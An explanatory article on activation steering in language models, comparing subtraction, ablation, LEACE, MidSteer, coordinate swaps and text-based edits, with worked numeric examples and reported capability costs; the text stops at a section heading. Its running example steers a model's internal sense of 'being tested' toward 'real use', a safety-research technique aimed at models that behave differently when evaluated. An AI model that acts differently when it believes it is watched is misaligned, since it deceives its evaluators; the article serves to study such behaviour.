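# Activation steering and its cost to a model's usefulness: pushing away from a concept or moving toward its counterpart

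## What is activation steering, and how is its cost measured?

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by adding something to its intermediate calculations, or removing something from them, while it runs. The model's weights stay the same. Researchers have used the technique to make chatbots more or less flattering, to raise or lower how often they refuse requests and, in safety work, to shift a model's internal representation of its situation from "this is a test" to "this is real use". Steering that is strong enough makes a model produce gibberish, and even gentle steering may remove some of its knowledge or reasoning ability without anyone noticing.

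### Hidden activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 Meta model used in much steering research, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden activation.

Each layer computes two corrections and adds them to the list. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write the update as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

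h_mid = h + attention(h)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

Each layer adds to the list instead of overwriting it, so the list carries a running total from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this total the residual stream. It is a convenient place to intervene because anything added at layer 13 is available to all later layers.

Steering rests on the claim that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction sets the proportions in which those numbers change together. If flattery has a direction, activations from a flattering sentence lie further along it than activations from a blunt one. This claim is called the linear representation hypothesis, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Elhage and colleagues with popularising it under that name in 2022.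 It has decent support, since simple linear classifiers can often read a concept off the activations and adding a direction often changes behaviour as expected. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists features that spread across several interacting subspaces and algorithms that depend on nonlinear transformations, and calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The strong version, in which every feature has its own clean and universal direction, is "almost certainly false" for these models according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), though some concepts come close enough over a useful range. A direction may therefore work well for small pushes and badly for large ones.

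### Making and applying a steering vector

To find a direction, a researcher collects two sets of inputs, one that shows the concept and one that does not, runs the model on both, and records the hidden activations at a chosen layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as topic, grammar and format, cancels out. The cancellation works best with contrastive pairs, two inputs meant to differ only in the concept of interest. Researchers usually record the last token, because attention has by then let it draw on everything before it, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains. The operator then runs the model on new text and edits its activations at the chosen layer and tokens:

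h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A positive value adds the concept and a negative value subtracts it.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. If the positive inputs average (4, 1) and the negative inputs average (1, 1), then v is (3, 0). A token at (2, 5) moves to (5, 5) when α is 1 and to (−1, 5) when α is −1. The second number, which might encode something unrelated, doesn't change. In a real model, v has thousands of entries, and some of them will disturb other things. The first number overshoots the positive average of 4 in one case and the negative average of 1 in the other, because the formula adds the same amount wherever the token started. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) treats this fixed shift as a major limitation of the additive method, because it doesn't account for how much of the behaviour the context already contains, so the same strength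 can give different results on different prompts.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built each vector from a single pair of prompts and called the technique activation addition. Their standard example subtracts the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". With that vector added, a model given the prompt "I hate you because" continued with a compliment. Another vector subtracts the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings". Adding it at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent.

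A single pair also captures any other differences between the two prompts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs (later papers often cite this work as Rimsky and colleagues). Each pair repeats a two-option question, ending with the answer letter "A" in one prompt and "B" in the other. The prompts differ only in that token, and the researchers recorded activations there. They added the vector at every position after the user's prompt and tested each layer separately; layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7-billion-parameter model. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that using more pairs greatly reduced the damage to Llama 3 70B's score on a general-knowledge exam. At steering strength 2, vectors from one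 pair lowered the score by 60 percent against the baseline, while vectors from 55 pairs lowered it by about 7 percent.

Activations tend to be longer in later layers, so with a steering vector of fixed length, the same α makes a larger relative change in early layers than in later ones. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the length of the added vector by the typical length of an activation at that layer. A relative strength of 0.2 then means that the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation at that layer. Behaviour also need not change in proportion to α. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) models steering as a shift in the log odds of a concept against its complement. The probability of the behaviour then follows an S-shaped curve, so a small change in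 α near the middle can flip what the model does, while the same change at either end has almost no effect.

### What counts as a cost

The capability cost of steering is the drop in a model's score on tasks unrelated to the steered concept. Researchers measure performance on these tasks in several ways, which often give different results.

Multiple-choice accuracy is the easiest to measure, usually with MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects from law to physics. Panickssery and colleagues cut its questions down to two options and recorded the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the right one. It was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with various vectors at strengths of 1 and −1, so they concluded that the harm was minimal. But those strengths are mild, and the same researchers found that larger ones spoiled the model's open-ended writing. MMLU can miss this damage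 because it asks only for a letter. When Izawa and colleagues steered two models toward six personas, MMLU fell by no more than 0.5 percent for all but one persona, which fabricates information, even at strengths where the models' writing had disintegrated. In other cases, MMLU does detect harm. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of steering for honesty lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score by 16 points, a sharper drop than on either of the other two benchmarks.

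Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means, roughly, that the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens each time. Two quite different tests go by this name. Raj has the steered model predict a fixed body of text, so a rise means that it has become worse at predicting ordinary prose. Izawa and colleagues give the steered model's output back to the unsteered model and score that. A rise in the second test may mean gibberish, or it may mean only that the output has become unusual, which was the point of steering. A phrase repeated over and over can score well, because it is easy to predict. In their experiments perplexity showed no clear relation to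 coherence. The choice of text matters for the first test too: the wedding vector of Turner and colleagues made GPT-2-XL better at predicting sentences about weddings.

A second language model, the judge, grades the answers for coherence and relevance. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, ask the judge to grade fluency from 0 to 2 and, separately, whether the answer addresses the instruction. They are right to separate the two, since a fluent paragraph about weddings is useless to someone who asked about tax. Judges catch collapses in the model's writing that exams miss, but papers define "coherence" differently. Izawa and colleagues count hallucinations against it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, instruct one judge that a completely incorrect answer could still score 100, so a steered model could become less accurate without its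 coherence score falling.

Task completion is the share of multi-step tasks that a model finishes correctly. It is the measure closest to what a user wants from a model, and small losses compound in it. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, independently and with no chance to fix mistakes, the model finishes about 82 percent of its tasks. At 95 percent per step, it finishes about 36 percent. A four-point drop that would look tolerable on an exam therefore more than halves the number of tasks finished. Because each task is scored pass or fail, the measure does not show which ability was lost, and it can miss real damage when the model notices and repairs its errors. Long tasks are also expensive to run, which keeps samples small.

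The early steering papers did not test anything of this kind, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine reasoning. Raj comes closer by using GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that a model solves in steps. Steering settings he had chosen to preserve scores on three multiple-choice benchmarks still lowered GSM8K scores by 10 points on average, although only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear drop individually. He also sampled free-form answers in matched sets of three, with one steered up, one steered down and one unsteered. In 12 of the 288 sets, at least one answer had not ended after 4,096 tokens, a failure that a multiple-choice test cannot detect.

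### Why the effect has to stand beside the cost

Setting α to zero eliminates all of these costs, so a report that steering left MMLU unchanged is of little use unless the reader also knows how much the behaviour changed. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two of Google's Gemma models and found that side effects generally grew with the intended effect. They plot each adjustable method as a curve, with expression of the target concept on one axis and average loss over eleven other measures on the other. If researchers test two methods at only one strength each, the results may be different points on the same curve. The steering methods look less impressive on this comparison than on narrower scores, because none of them expressed a concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without a larger average loss.

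Raj instead sets a budget for the loss in accuracy first, then looks for the largest steering effect within it. For each of three benchmarks, he takes the lower bound of the confidence interval on the change in accuracy, and none of these bounds may show a loss larger than the budget. With a budget of one percentage point, the best permitted strength was zero in 32 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. He notes that this strictness comes partly from sampling noise, because wide intervals make even harmless settings look risky.

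Combining effect and cost into one number hides how much of each there was. Hao and colleagues multiply a judged behaviour score by a judged coherence score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A behaviour score of 0.9 with coherence of 0.4 gives 0.36, and so does 0.6 with 0.6, yet only the second model is likely to be useful. Averaging over many targets can also hide differences between them. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports average coherence of 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Steering matched or beat prompting at instilling personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, so the loss of coherence may have come with a large effect on traits and very little on imitation. It also helps to measure effect and cost on the same kind of output. Raj found that vectors that reliably shifted hallucination in multiple-choice answers slightly increased it in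 free-form answers, whether they were added or subtracted.

The difference-of-means recipe does not specify what belongs in the negative set. Subtracting a vector that contrasts "Love" with "Hate" moves a model toward hate, whereas subtracting one that contrasts weddings with a blank space moves it away from weddings but toward nothing in particular. The complement in Bigelow and colleagues' model is similarly open-ended, since it includes any behaviour that does not fit the target concept. An operator who wants to suppress a concept can thus push away from it, by subtraction or by ablation (removing its direction altogether), or move toward a named counterpart, such as "real" for "test". The question is whether, for the same effect on behaviour, a model keeps more of its knowledge, reasoning, writing and ability to finish tasks when the method names a replacement for the suppressed concept.

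## How does pushing away from a concept differ from moving toward a counterpart?

Pushing away from a concept and moving toward its counterpart both lower the concept's component in the hidden activation, but only the second also raises the counterpart's component. The two methods can start from the same recordings and use nearly the same arithmetic, so the difference is easiest to see with numbers small enough to check by hand.

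Suppose that an activation has three numbers. The first is high when a prompt looks like a test of the model, the second is high when it looks like real use, and the third encodes something unrelated, such as the topic. A researcher has recorded the average activation for three sets of prompts:

neutral mean n = (1, 1, 2)

test mean t = (4, 1, 2)

real mean r = (1, 3, 2)

The activation to edit is h = (5, 1, 3). It comes from a prompt that looks more like a test than the average test prompt. Concepts in a real model overlap and don't have separate coordinates, but the same formulas apply.

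### Pushing away from "test"

The simplest method subtracts the usual difference of means, here test minus neutral:

h′ = h − α(t − n)

In the example, t − n is (3, 0, 0), so a steering strength of 1 gives (2, 1, 3). The "test" number falls by three and the other two don't change. It ends at 2, above the neutral value of 1, because this activation started one unit above the test mean. The same shift would move a token with nothing test-like about it from (1, 1, 2) to (−2, 1, 2).

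Ablation fits the amount to the token. The operator first scales the concept vector to length 1 and calls the result s. The dot product ⟨h, s⟩, which multiplies matching entries and adds them up, measures how far h extends along s. Ablation removes exactly that much:

h′ = h − ⟨h, s⟩s

Here s is (1, 0, 0) and the dot product is 5, so h becomes (0, 1, 3). Every token's first number is now 0, whether the token came from a test or not, so later layers can no longer use that direction to detect the concept.

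*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the part that ablation removes by a strength β. A β of 1 removes all of it, 0.5 removes half, and 2 flips the sign, turning the 5 into −5. The paper describes this flip as replacing a concept with its absence, which is accurate only if zero lies midway between presence and absence. Its proof that the flip is the best available edit does assume that activations average zero and vary equally in all directions. In the example, a neutral prompt has a value of 1, not 0 or −5.

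Plain ablation therefore overshoots too, by one unit. Nothing guarantees that zero is an ordinary value along a concept's direction, since activations in real models rarely average zero. Ablation to the mean deals with this by removing only the deviation from a chosen mean m:

h′ = h − ⟨h − m, s⟩s

With the neutral mean as m, h becomes (1, 1, 3), and every other token gets the neutral "test" value as well.

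A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without any contrastive pairs. It is a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The offset b is fixed, each d is a direction, and each f says how much of that direction the activation contains. Most of the amounts are zero for any given token. To turn feature i down from fᵢ to a lower value g, the operator edits the original activation:

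h′ = h − (fᵢ − g)dᵢ

Suppose the dictionary includes a "test" feature with direction (1, 0, 0), and the autoencoder assigns h an amount of 4. Turning the feature off gives (1, 1, 3), and halving it gives (3, 1, 3). The formula subtracts from h itself, not from the rebuilt version, so anything the autoencoder failed to capture stays in place. Turning a feature off also leaves a token unchanged if the feature was already off there, whereas subtracting a fixed vector shifts every token alike. However, the dictionary may lack the feature an operator wants. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) mentions unpredictable gaps in what SAE features cover. Someone also has to work out what each feature stands for from the texts that activate it most.

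### Erasing a concept with the smallest change

A linear classifier multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight and adds up the results. A concept has been removed, as far as these classifiers are concerned, when none of them can predict it better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that this happens if, and only if, every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are enough because, with a convex loss, a classifier's average loss over a class can't be lower than its loss at the mean of that class. When the class means are equal, the classifier therefore does no better than if it saw the same point every time.

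Ablating the difference between two means already meets this condition. In the example it sends both the test mean and the neutral mean to (0, 1, 2). Many other edits meet it too, however, and some of them change the activations much less. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the edit with the smallest average squared change among all affine ones, meaning those that multiply by a matrix and add a constant:

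h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

The formula first subtracts the overall mean μ from h. The matrix W then rescales the result so that activations vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated (statisticians call this whitening). P keeps only the part that lies along the difference between the class means in those rescaled coordinates, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts this part from the original h. For a concept with two classes, P covers at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out.

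If activations already vary equally in every direction, the rescaling makes no difference and LEACE amounts to ablation to the overall mean. Suppose half of the researcher's prompts are tests and half are neutral. The average first number is then 2.5, and h becomes (2.5, 1, 3). The first number of a typical neutral activation also changes, rising from 1 to 2.5. LEACE therefore moves both groups to the overall mean, which is close to neutral only when tests are rare in the data.

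Whitening matters when coordinates are correlated. If each extra unit on the third number usually goes with an extra half unit on the first, then h's third number, which is one above average, accounts for 0.5 of the 2.5 by which its first number exceeds the mean. LEACE removes only the remaining 2 and leaves h at (3, 1, 3). The class means still coincide, because test and neutral prompts have the same average on the third number. LEACE therefore keeps variation that doesn't help to tell the classes apart, which plain ablation would have deleted.

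Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies encoded with BERT, a language model from 2018. After they erased gender, a classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The gap between men and women in how often it predicted the right profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. In another experiment, they erased part of speech from BERT's activations, using 18 categories such as noun and verb. LEACE reduced the number of usable dimensions by 17. An older method, which repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the direction it uses, removed 360 and still didn't fully erase the concept.

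After a concept is erased at one layer, later layers may recompute it from what is left. Belrose and colleagues therefore erased parts of speech at every layer, fitting each layer's formula after they had edited the layers before it. LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, normally needs 0.69 bits per byte to encode ordinary text, where fewer bits mean better predictions. With parts of speech erased, it needed 1.73 bits, and 3.24 when they used a similar method that ignores correlations between coordinates. Erasing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. The comparison favors small edits, since the cruder method did about two and a half times as much damage removing the same concept. It also shows that even the smallest edit that removes a concept can do a lot of damage when the model depends on that concept, as any language model depends on grammar.

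LEACE doesn't guarantee that nonlinear classifiers will fail to detect the erased concept, and Belrose and colleagues doubt that any general method could do so without destroying useful information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that even a linear score can sometimes still rank members of one class above members of the other, because two groups with the same mean can have differently shaped distributions. A variant called SPLINCE lets the operator protect a second property during erasure by preserving its covariance with the activations, but none of these methods specifies what a prompt should look like once it no longer looks like a test.

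### Moving toward "real"

The plainest way to supply a replacement is to add the difference between the paired means:

h′ = h + α(r − t)

In the example, r − t is (−3, 2, 0), and adding it at a strength of 1 gives (2, 3, 3). The first number is 2, the same as after plain subtraction, but the second has risen from 1 to 3, the average for real use. Subtraction, ablation and erasure all left the second number at 1.

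The vector breaks down into two familiar pieces:

r − t = (r − n) − (t − n)

Moving toward the counterpart subtracts the same "test" vector, at the same strength, and also adds a "real" vector, (0, 2, 0). If the two methods reduce capability by different amounts, the added vector must be responsible. It could make the loss larger by disturbing something else in the model. But it may also make the loss smaller by moving the activation to a combination that occurs often in the model, whereas plain subtraction leaves it at (2, 1, 3), which is low on both "test" and "real".

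Doubling the strength overshoots in both cases. Subtracting the "test" vector twice gives (−1, 1, 3), where the first number is well below the neutral average. Adding the paired difference twice gives (−1, 5, 3), where the first number is just as low and the second is far past the real mean. The operator can check the result against a named destination, but naming one doesn't prevent the addition from going past it.

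### Exchanging two concepts' coordinates

A swap uses the token's own values instead of a fixed shift. It needs one direction for each concept, measures how much of each the activation contains, and exchanges the two amounts. In the example, the coordinates for "test" and "real" are 5 and 1, so h becomes (1, 5, 3). The replacement concept takes on the strength of the one it replaces, which may be higher than in a typical activation. Here the "real" coordinate ends up two units above the real mean.

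Anthropic's researchers used swaps like this throughout *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from July 2026. They argue that language models keep a small set of concepts available for reporting and reasoning, apart from a much larger amount of automatic processing. To find directions for those concepts they built a tool called the Jacobian lens. It starts from a tiny change to the activation at one layer and token, and works out how this changes the final layer's activation at the same token and all later ones. To a first approximation the answer is a matrix of slopes, which mathematicians call a Jacobian. The researchers averaged it over token positions and a thousand prompts:

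J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

In this formula, t and t′ are token positions. A language model's unembedding matrix, U, turns the final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Each row of the product UJ is therefore a direction at the earlier layer that corresponds to one token. Moving the activation along the "spider" row makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to write "spider" now or later. Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts separates this general tendency from whatever a single prompt happens to do with spiders. An older tool, the logit lens, applies U directly, as if all layers used the same coordinates, and gives unreadable results in early layers. The Jacobian lens needs no contrastive pairs, but its basic form covers only concepts whose name is a single token.

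To exchange a source concept for a target, the researchers put the two directions side by side in a matrix V and computed:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. It divides the activation between the two directions without counting their overlap twice, which matters for concepts as close as spider and ant. The part of the activation outside the plane of the two directions stays the same.

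Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, completed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to 6. Ablating "spider" could have shown that the concept mattered, but not that replacing it with "ant" would give 6. In another case, Sonnet was completing a rhyme for "night" and was about to write "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" produced "morning light", so the word before the rhyme also changed to fit the new plan.

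Over 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, swapping that step for a random target from the same category produced the expected answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect earlier in the network than direct swaps of the answer, by about 17 percent of its depth, which suggests that the "spider" direction does not simply contain some of the answer "8". A further experiment applied a single swap, such as France for China, to several questions about the same thing, including its capital, language and continent. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Swapping more strongly than the formula specifies can therefore bring behaviour closer to what the operator wants, presumably because two directions capture only part of how the model represents a country. Most failures came where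 the source concept was already weak in the lens before the swap, and number words were the worst category.

Swapping "Spanish" for "French" shows how selective these edits can be. The researchers gave Sonnet a Spanish passage followed by a question. With the swap, the model said the language was French, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language, and gave the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. Yet when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and it could still spot a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. Eight passages showed the same pattern. The researchers edited only the tokens of the question, so some of the fluent Spanish may have come from the untouched passage. A related experiment avoided this problem by editing every position. It moved the lens's count of characters per line from the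 forties to the sixties. The model's stated line width changed from 46 to 65, but it still broke its lines at the same point.

A swap in lens coordinates can therefore change what a model reports and reasons with while its other processing continues as before. This is good for fluency, but the edit is incomplete if an operator wants the model to act in every respect as if the text were French.

Averages over prompts capture more of a concept's representation than the lens does, but much of the extra has little influence on the model's answers. The researchers recorded activations for requests of the form "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the mean over 100 other concepts. A handful of lens directions accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in the resulting vectors. Swapping that small part put the target among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials,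 while swapping the remainder did so in 5 percent. Both edits were scaled to the same size. Most of the length of a steering vector made from means may therefore come from components that barely affect the intended answer, though the language experiment suggests that some of them matter for other tasks.

### Rewriting a description of the activation

An operator can also describe the counterpart in plain English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other turns the explanation back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for closely reconstructing the original activation, and the reconstructions recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the originals.

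To steer, they edit the explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then converted both versions of the text into activations and took the difference Δ:

Δ = activation(edited text) − activation(original text)

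h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The double bars stand for length, so α is again a relative strength, here measured against the length of h. This is the same idea as adding a difference between paired means, except that each "mean" is a reconstruction from a single description. Adding the difference to h also preserves whatever both reconstructions missed, which replacing h with the new reconstruction would discard.

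When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers edited one token at one layer, and they suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at a different layer. They also had to decide what else changes when a rabbit becomes a mouse, which is why they included cheese. In the other methods, these changes are determined by the recordings.

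### Switching concepts with the smallest change

LEACE makes the smallest edit that erases a concept. Gaintseva and colleagues asked for the smallest edit that replaces one concept with another. Their first version, LEACE-Switch, applies when every input belongs to one of two classes. The requirement for erasure is that the edited activations have zero covariance with the class label. LEACE-Switch requires the original covariance with its sign reversed:

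Cov(h′, Z) = −Cov(h, Z)

Z is 1 for one class and 0 for the other. The solution is LEACE with the subtracted part doubled, which reflects activations through the overall mean instead of flattening them onto it. Suppose half the prompts are tests and half are real use, with equal variance in every direction. The overall mean is then (2.5, 2, 2), and the reflection moves the test mean exactly to the real-use mean and h to about (0.6, 3.9, 3).

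LEACE-Switch also sends the real mean to the test mean, so an operator who leaves it running on all traffic would make genuine requests look like tests. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B wrote a story about a motorcycle, ordinary reflection with a horse-to-motorcycle vector produced an old stallion. The basic assumption that a text concerns one concept or the other also fails for many pairs. Most text, for example, concerns neither horses nor motorcycles.

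MidSteer removes both restrictions by giving each concept its own label. Z₁ marks inputs with the source concept and Z₂ marks inputs with the target, and an input may have neither. The requirement becomes:

Cov(h′, Z₁) = Cov(h, Z₂)

After the edit, source inputs must relate to the activations as target inputs did before it. Write c₁ for Cov(h, Z₁) and c₂ for Cov(h, Z₂). Any matrix that maps c₁ to c₂ will satisfy the requirement, so the change that it makes must send c₁ to c₂ − c₁. The smallest change does only that, and does nothing to activations at right angles to c₁ in the whitened coordinates. The squared distance is convex and the requirement is linear, which guarantees that no other solution is better. The result, with β as the strength, is:

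h′ = h + β(c₂ − c₁) · k, where k = (Wc₁)⁺W(h − μ)

This looks worse than it is. The covariance of an activation with a yes-or-no label equals the share of inputs with that label times the distance from the overall mean to the mean of those inputs. If source and target are equally common in the data, the shares cancel and the formula reduces to:

h′ = h + βk(r − t)

Here k is rescaled to equal 1 at the test mean and 0 at the overall mean. In this case, MidSteer adds the difference between paired means at each token, in proportion to how test-like the token is.

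Suppose test and real prompts are equally common but both rare, so that the overall mean is close to the neutral mean, and activations vary equally in every direction. The "test" value of h is 4 above neutral, while the average test prompt's is 3 above, so k is 4/3 and h becomes about (1, 3.7, 3). The test mean moves exactly to the real mean. The real mean has a k of zero and doesn't move, so genuine requests stay as they are. If real prompts were twice as common as tests in the data, the test mean would land at (1, 5, 2), twice as far from neutral as it should. The mix of prompts in the sample therefore acts as a second strength setting, which is easy to overlook.

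When no input has the target label, c₂ is zero and MidSteer reduces to LEACE. Erasure is therefore the special case in which the source concept moves to the overall average. The method fails when c₁ is zero, because the source concept then leaves no linear trace at the chosen layer.

Gaintseva and colleagues estimated the concept covariances from 1,000 prompts and the general covariance from 50,000, although results on Llama 2 7B changed little beyond 5,000. They edited the output of every attention layer. Since the edit is affine, they could build it into the model's weights, so generation runs as fast as before. Their pairs included "dog" to "cat" and "toxicity" to "helpfulness", and the formula can be applied to either, whether or not the target makes sense as a replacement. They report better trade-offs for MidSteer than for the reflections.

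### The reference point decides

It would be natural to sort these methods by sign, with subtraction on one side and addition on the other. That doesn't work. Subtracting the difference between test and real gives the same result as adding the difference between real and test:

h − (t − r) = h + (r − t) = (2, 3, 3)

The difference between (2, 3, 3) and (2, 1, 3) is the negative set, which contains real requests in the first and neutral prompts in the second. A paper that reports subtracting a "test" vector without describing its negative set hasn't specified its method.

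The choice is also a matter of degree. If a quarter of the supposedly neutral prompts are real requests, the neutral mean becomes (1, 1.5, 2), and subtracting the new vector takes h to (2, 1.5, 3), which is a small, unintended step toward "real". When almost all non-test prompts are real use, an ordinary set of them is nearly the same as the counterpart set.

The reference point can matter a lot when steering adds a behaviour. In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) steered GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to perform simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. One version of the vector was the plain average of activations from examples of the task, so its reference point was zero. The other was mean-centered, which means that a more general average was subtracted to cancel what all activations share. With the best layer and strength for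 each version, mean-centering raised accuracy from 32 to 64 percent on naming capitals and from 19 to 34 percent on translating English to French, but only from 93 to 95 percent on capitalizing words. Postmus and Abreu did not test how either version affected the model's general ability.

Their own method gives a region as the destination, where the others give a point. They multiply the activation by a matrix, called a conceptor, that keeps the directions in which the example activations are large and shrinks the rest:

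h′ = βCh, where C = R(R + I/a²)⁻¹

R contains the product of every pair of activation entries, averaged over the examples, I is the identity matrix, and a sets how much the conceptor lets through. The conceptor, C, reached 82 percent on capitals without mean-centering. Its complement, I − C, keeps what the conceptor would shrink, so in principle the same recordings can also be used to push activations out of the region.

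The operation matters as well as the reference point. Ablating the direction between test and real moves h to (2, 3, 3). Adding the paired difference gives the same result, but only by a coincidence of the numbers. Ablation sends the test mean and the real mean to the same point, about (1.7, 2.5, 2), so it removes the distinction between test and real and makes genuine requests look less genuine. An operator who wants the model to treat everything as real use needs a paired reference and an operation that leaves real activations unchanged. MidSteer comes closest to this among the affine methods. Plain addition would push an already real activation from (1, 3, 2) to (−2, 5, 2).

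| Method | h = (5, 1, 3) becomes | Length of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract test minus neutral | (2, 1, 3) | 3.0 |
| Ablate "test" to zero | (0, 1, 3) | 5.0 |
| Ablate "test" to the neutral mean | (1, 1, 3) | 4.0 |
| LEACE, half tests and half neutral | (2.5, 1, 3) | 2.5 |
| Add real minus test | (2, 3, 3) | 3.6 |
| Exchange the two coordinates | (1, 5, 3) | 5.7 |
| LEACE-Switch, half tests and half real | (0.6, 3.9, 3) | 5.3 |
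| MidSteer, both concepts rare | (1, 3.7, 3) | 4.8 |

Neither the distance moved nor closeness to a typical activation separates the two kinds of method. Ablation to zero moves h further than adding the paired difference does, and (2, 1, 3) is exactly as far from the neutral mean as (2, 3, 3) is from the real mean. If the model often processes text that is neither a test nor a real request, both points are ordinary activations, and moving toward the counterpart has no obvious advantage. But if nearly every prompt is a test or a real request, later layers have seldom received the combination (2, 1, 3) and may process it badly.

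## When does a concept have a coherent counterpart?

The paired formulas can be computed from any two sets of recordings. An operator could subtract the mean for "horse" from the mean for "tax return" and add the difference to every activation. But the result makes sense only if the second concept is a coherent counterpart of the first, meaning a state that the model could represent in place of the first, in the same text, with everything else unchanged.

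### Directions between values

The theory of steering vectors already includes part of this requirement. Bigelow and colleagues draw on work by Park and colleagues, who treat a concept as a variable with several possible values. Gender can be male or female, and language can be English, Russian or Spanish. A concept vector is the direction from one value to another in a fixed order, such as male to female or English to Russian. On this account, "female" alone has no vector, because a direction needs both a start and an end.

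The reason lies in how a model chooses its next word. The probability depends on the product of two lists of numbers, λ(x) for the text so far and γ for each candidate word:

p(word | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(word))

The log odds between two words therefore depend only on the difference between their lists:

log [p(queen | x) / p(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

Adding αv to λ(x) changes these log odds by αv · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). A good male-to-female vector raises the odds of "queen" over "king" and of "woman" over "man" by similar amounts, without changing the odds between "king" and "man". This is possible because male words have female counterparts.

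Wedding words have no such counterparts. If an edit only lowers the scores of words such as "bride" and "bouquet", all other words gain the lost probability in proportion to what they already had. The context then determines the replacement, so the operator doesn't choose it.

According to Bigelow and colleagues, Park and colleagues also show that if a model has learned the right odds between a concept and its complement, all directions that raise the concept's probability are parallel and match the usual steering vector. The complement is the same as the counterpart when a concept has two values, but it is a blend of all the other values when there are three or more.

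### The counterpart must be a definite state

An easy test is to try to write down what the model should produce after the replacement. When "French" replaces "Spanish", the correct answers can be looked up in an atlas, which is how Anthropic's researchers could tell that their swap had worked. "Weddings" has no single correct replacement. A story about a bride choosing a cake might become a story about a birthday, a funeral or a bakery, and the wedding vector of Turner and colleagues provides no basis for choosing among them.

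Many behaviours fall between these two cases. Refusing a request has a fairly clear alternative, complying with it, but honesty does not, since a model can fail to be honest by flattering the user, hedging or changing the subject.

### The two ends must exclude each other

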